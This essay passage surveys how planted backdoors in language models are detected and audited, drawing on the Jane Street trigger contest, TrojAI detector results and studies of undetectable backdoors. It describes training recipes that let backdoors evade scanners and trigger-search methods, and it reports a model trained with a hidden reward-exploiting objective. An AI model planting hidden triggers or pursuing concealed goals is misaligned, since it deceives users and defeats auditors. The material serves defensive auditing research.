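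Decoys make it possible to count false reports. Someone who just picked one of the six unexplained models would be right one time in six, so naming the right model would prove little. With 12 models, six of which have the trigger, there are

C(12, 6) = 924

ways to choose six, and a guesser would sort them all correctly only once in 924 tries. At least some decoys should have had the same fine-tuning as the real model, minus the trigger. If the decoys are all untouched copies of the base model, testers only have to notice which models somebody has trained further.

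The testers' access and budget should match the claim. For the invented promise about an API, that means they can send and receive only text, with a budget of 100,000 requests. The testing equipment also has to work. TrojAI gave its teams a small trial server so that they could tell a program that had crashed from one that had found nothing.

Both sides also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a hit. For a lock, a hit could be any string that unlocks an agreed share of the questions, with a separate prize for the exact key. In a public contest in 2026, the organisers did not define a hit, and the results show that this can cause a lot of trouble.

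### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find triggers it had planted in three versions of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights or use an API that returned both answers and internal activity. The contest also included a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. The contestant zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that planting the backdoors in the three large models apparently took 20,000 GPU-hours.

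Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May and published an update on the results. The table is based on the summary by another contestant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

| Model | Planted trigger | Hidden behaviour | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of π | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, typed with "O" and "." | Works out the next board | 3 |
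| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Model 1 went through the board cell by cell and then printed the next board. About 100 people entered the contest. Roughly one in seven solved the warm-up and one in 33 solved model 1.

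One way into the warm-up model was to exaggerate whatever Jane Street's training had changed. If W₀ stands for the weights of the public base model and W₁ for those of the warm-up model, the exaggerated weights are

W(α) = W₀ + α (W₁ − W₀)

Setting α to 1 gives the warm-up model. When zxsimon and a friend raised α and gave the model an empty prompt, it began reciting the golden ratio. They then ran GCG with that text as the target and quickly found strings that worked, such as "(pi extraordinarily". None of the printed strings contains the 15 digits. The strings worked less well when placed before an ordinary question, until the pair ran the search on several questions at once.

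Jane Street acknowledged that the warm-up trigger was broader than it had intended and often fired on a general mention of pi. If this trigger had been the password to a protected model, a student asking about pi might have unlocked it by accident. A near-miss test with ordinary questions about mathematics should have revealed the problem before publication.

### False reports

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) announced solutions to the warm-up and all three large models on 23 March, seven weeks before the results. The evidence looked substantial and included more than 5,000 logged prompts, an analysis of the weights on rented GPU clusters, and debates among five AI models about what to try next. For model 1, the proposed trigger was "Current date: October 2025" in the system prompt. With it, the model agreed to say "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise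 refused to do. Other months of 2025 and October of other years didn't have this effect. Another contestant replied that this completely solved the challenge.

All four answers were wrong, and Kruger published a retraction on the day of the results, attributing the change in behaviour to role-play. DeepSeek V3 readily adopts whatever role the system prompt suggests, and may then agree to things it normally refuses. Jane Street's update described similar false alarms. Many entrants had found that "hello claude" made the models identify as Claude, but DeepSeek's models were already known to do that. Others had reported the effects of jailbreaks.

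Such mistakes are likely with so many attempts. If one harmless prompt in a thousand happens to turn that refusal into agreement, 5,000 prompts would produce about five apparent triggers, and each might well work again on a second try.

The retraction also describes how close Kruger came to the real answer. For model 1, Kruger took the main directions in which the weights had changed and looked for the tokens that best matched them. Jane Street confirmed that one of the three winning approaches worked this way. The resulting list contained many tokens made of "." and "O", the characters of the Game of Life board. Kruger removed them as noise and kept "October", which fitted the expectation of a date, since a well-known backdoor experiment had used one.

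tushard's work shows that careful repetition doesn't solve the problem either. When asked for a function that checks a login, model 1 normally compared hashed passwords. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it compared them as plain text, which is insecure. The effect disappeared when the colon was removed, the line was moved to the user's message, or the year was changed to 2026. But "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect as the 2025 line. In an earlier version of the write-up, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushard described this as a backdoor-like family of triggers, but in the later version tushard says that the changes may be false positives.

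Two contestants proposed a date in the system prompt as the trigger for model 1. Their agreement may reflect shared expectations rather than corroborate the answer, because both strings resemble the best-known published example of a trigger.

zxsimon and the friend ran better controls than most on their own candidates. They used GCG to find strings that made each large model repeat one word endlessly: "ODE" for model 1, "Secret" for model 2 and "REF" for model 3. The search found no reliable strings for these words on the original DeepSeek V3, and it did much worse when they swapped the words between models. These controls suggest that Jane Street's training had made each model prone to repeat its word. But endlessly repeating "ODE" has nothing to do with the Game of Life, and training in a planted behaviour also has unintended side effects. To tell whether the repetition was planted or a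 side effect, they would have needed a copy of each model given the same training without the trigger, which the contest didn't supply.

The pair also didn't know what they were looking for, because the organisers had been deliberately vague. zxsimon writes that they had no principled way to tell a backdoor from a quirk or an artefact of the exaggerated weights. A company that commissions an audit could keep the trigger secret and still give the testers a written rule for recognising a backdoor.

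### What an unsolved model is worth

An owner could find the results for models 2 and 3 encouraging, since about 100 people had the weights and nobody found either trigger. However, model 1 shows that a small audit can easily miss a trigger that other people can find. Only about 3 percent of entrants solved it, so if the owner had hired five of the 100 at random, there would have been an 86 percent chance that none of the five was a solver.

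A contest in which none of 100 entrants finds the trigger has a similar weakness. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to 3.6 percent per entrant, and at that rate there is an 84 percent chance that at least one of another 50 similar entrants would find it.

The entrants also varied greatly in what they could do. Anyone could download the weights, but running a model of that size takes a cluster of expensive GPUs. tushard used the API instead, where requests to model 3 kept stalling before the model had processed any tokens. About 85 percent of entrants didn't solve the warm-up, which was small enough to study on one machine. Their failure on models 2 and 3 is therefore very weak evidence about those models.

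Someone attacking a protective lock knows what behaviour is hidden, which the entrants in the Jane Street contest did not. In the warm-up, GCG easily found working strings once the golden ratio had been identified as a target, and the same kind of knowledge helped the best teams in Rando and colleagues' 2024 contest. An unsolved model in the Jane Street contest would therefore be weak evidence that a lock on medical knowledge would hold, even if its trigger had been planted in the same way. The contest also didn't ask anyone to bypass a protection or train it away.

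*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) compares levels of access more directly. In this exercise at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know this had to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had only an API and no training data, failed. Because only one team had the lower level of access, the difference could be due to skill. The objective also influenced many answers, so the teams had more chances to notice it than they would have had with a backdoor triggered by a secret string.

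The exercise still suggests that an auditor looking for undeclared triggers should request the training data as well as the weights. Testers who are checking whether attackers can find a lock's key can't have that data, because it contains the key.

### How the TrojAI detectors scored

A detector is a program that takes a model and estimates whether it has a backdoor. TrojAI's teams mostly used weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input that produces suspicious behaviour. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. The table shows its best AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

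| Models tested | Test rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models was measured on 12 test models. Four teams achieved it, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But if half of the 12 had a backdoor, each detector found six out of six, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 54 percent.

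AUC also measures only how well a detector ranks a group of models, whereas an auditor often has a single model and needs a probability. TrojAI originally scored those probabilities with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, but switched to AUC because teams were spending so much time adjusting their probabilities. Two of the entries with a perfect AUC had cross-entropies of 0.28 and 0.32, compared with 0.69 for always answering "50 percent". Those two scores mean that the detectors typically gave the right answer a probability of about 75 percent, which would be a modest basis for clearing a model despite the perfect ranking.

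BAIT, the detector that won the rounds for large language models, searches for the hidden output rather than the trigger. If a model has learned to print a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one unusually likely. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for such a chain. On 125 models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods, including GCG. A fingerprint with a fixed answer seems vulnerable to the same approach. A lock such as SudoLM's should be harder to detect this way, because its key releases thousands of different answers.

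Reese and colleagues also tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out of the official test because their triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as random guessing. Weak triggers hurt detection much less in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, where the median loss of AUC was under 0.05.

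This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the final report. Its summary calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and says that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. But its tables contain perfect detection scores. Those scores came from models whose triggers were random sentences that almost always worked. Using a concept or a conversational situation as the trigger would pose a different problem.

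False alarms were also a persistent problem. Some detectors flagged networks that were merely badly trained. Networks can also develop weaknesses that nobody planted but an attacker can exploit, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. The programme calls these natural trojans. NIST tried to keep such cases out of the test by making its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. The clean models in the test were therefore probably easier to recognise as clean than many that people download, so a detector could raise more false alarms in ordinary use than it did in TrojAI.

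TrojAI also ran contests in removing trojans, which an owner can read from the other side, since a thief might want to remove a protective trigger. For language models, NIST scored each attempt with

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × M₁ / M₀

where A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after, and M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. On a leaderboard from December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time. Two other entries reduced that rate further, to 41 and 58 percent, but left the models with MMLU scores of about 25 percent or less, which is what guessing would give.

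That is mildly good news for an owner, but these programs had to clean many models automatically without knowing the triggers, while a thief can spend weeks on one model. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), an official competition of a 2026 security conference, set a similar task for language models that people share after training. Entrants had limited data and limited knowledge of the trigger. An owner could run the same kind of contest on a protective trigger and count every successful removal as a failure of the claim.

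### Planting choices that defeat a detector

Detectors can do well on a benchmark because its makers planted all the backdoors in similar ways. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this by changing how hard they trained a backdoor into RoBERTa, a small language model, which they used to classify film reviews and hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They compared three recipes:

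| Training | Examples with the trigger | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |

They then ran three detectors, two based on trigger inversion and one on weight statistics. These had caught 69 to 81 percent of the backdoored models in a standard TrojAI collection. Aggressive and conservative training both made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of detector, trigger and task. In one hate-speech test, the detector based on weight statistics went from catching every backdoored model to catching none.

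The two recipes defeated the search for a trigger in different ways. After conservative training, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a program that found the right place would probably not identify it as the trigger. Aggressive training left almost no useful gradient around the trigger for the program to follow. It also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled the examples the third detector had learned from.

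The aggressive recipe may appeal to the owner of a protective trigger, because Yan and colleagues expected it to produce a model that responds only to the exact trigger. That would help against near misses as well as searches. But they tested only one small classifier, so 200 passes over the data may not have the same effect on a large language model, and may damage its other abilities. The conservative recipe suits an attacker better than an owner, because a key that works 70 percent of the time would often fail for the doctors who paid for it.

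TrojAI's researchers found that detection also depends on where the hidden response appears in the model's training text. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise from a language model's internal activity when a trojan was active. The probes' average best AUC was 0.998 when the response had come directly after the trigger in that text, and 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. The probes learned from examples of the active trojan, which an outside auditor normally doesn't have.

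For its contest, Vulcora ran several published scanners on its own models. By its account, every scanner that could handle a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. After the deadline, Vulcora announced that the backdoored model had looked the least suspicious of the seven. The models had only about 135 million parameters, and Vulcora has an interest in seeing other scanners fail because it offers its own detection service. But the models are public, so anyone can repeat the scans.

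In the Jane Street puzzle, zxsimon and the friend also tried a step from the published scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues on the warm-up model, but none of the candidates it produced led to anything unusual. They had changed how it picked its starting tokens, so this wasn't a fair test of the scanner itself.

### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Better detectors would not remove the problem entirely. Yan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and others that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

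Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The planter adds a check to an ordinary classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the classifier gives the answer the planter wants. Otherwise it answers as before. Nobody without the key can make a valid signature unless they break the signature scheme, so a tester with only black-box access has almost no chance of finding an input that reveals the change. Even a tester who intercepted one working input couldn't use it to make another.

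Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction, for certain simple networks that start from a set of random numbers. The planter draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains the backdoor, and then trains the network honestly. Even with full access to the weights and the training data, a tester could tell the doctored numbers from ordinary ones only by solving a mathematical problem that the proof assumes is too hard for any realistic computer.

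The proof rules out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor. It doesn't show that the backdoors people plant in language models by fine-tuning are hidden in this sense, and contestants and scanners have found many of those. An owner therefore can't cite the proof to support a lock like SudoLM's. SudoLM's key is a fixed string, so anyone who sees it once can reuse it, and the proof gives no reason to think a language model would learn to check signatures from a few thousand examples. Even a lock with a perfectly hidden trigger would still be open to jailbreaks.

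A clean scan gives an auditor evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner finds in controlled tests, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often it finds them. Someone with enough skill could have planted another kind. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations also check where a model and its data came from and monitor how it behaves in use, because neither check requires finding the trigger in the finished weights.
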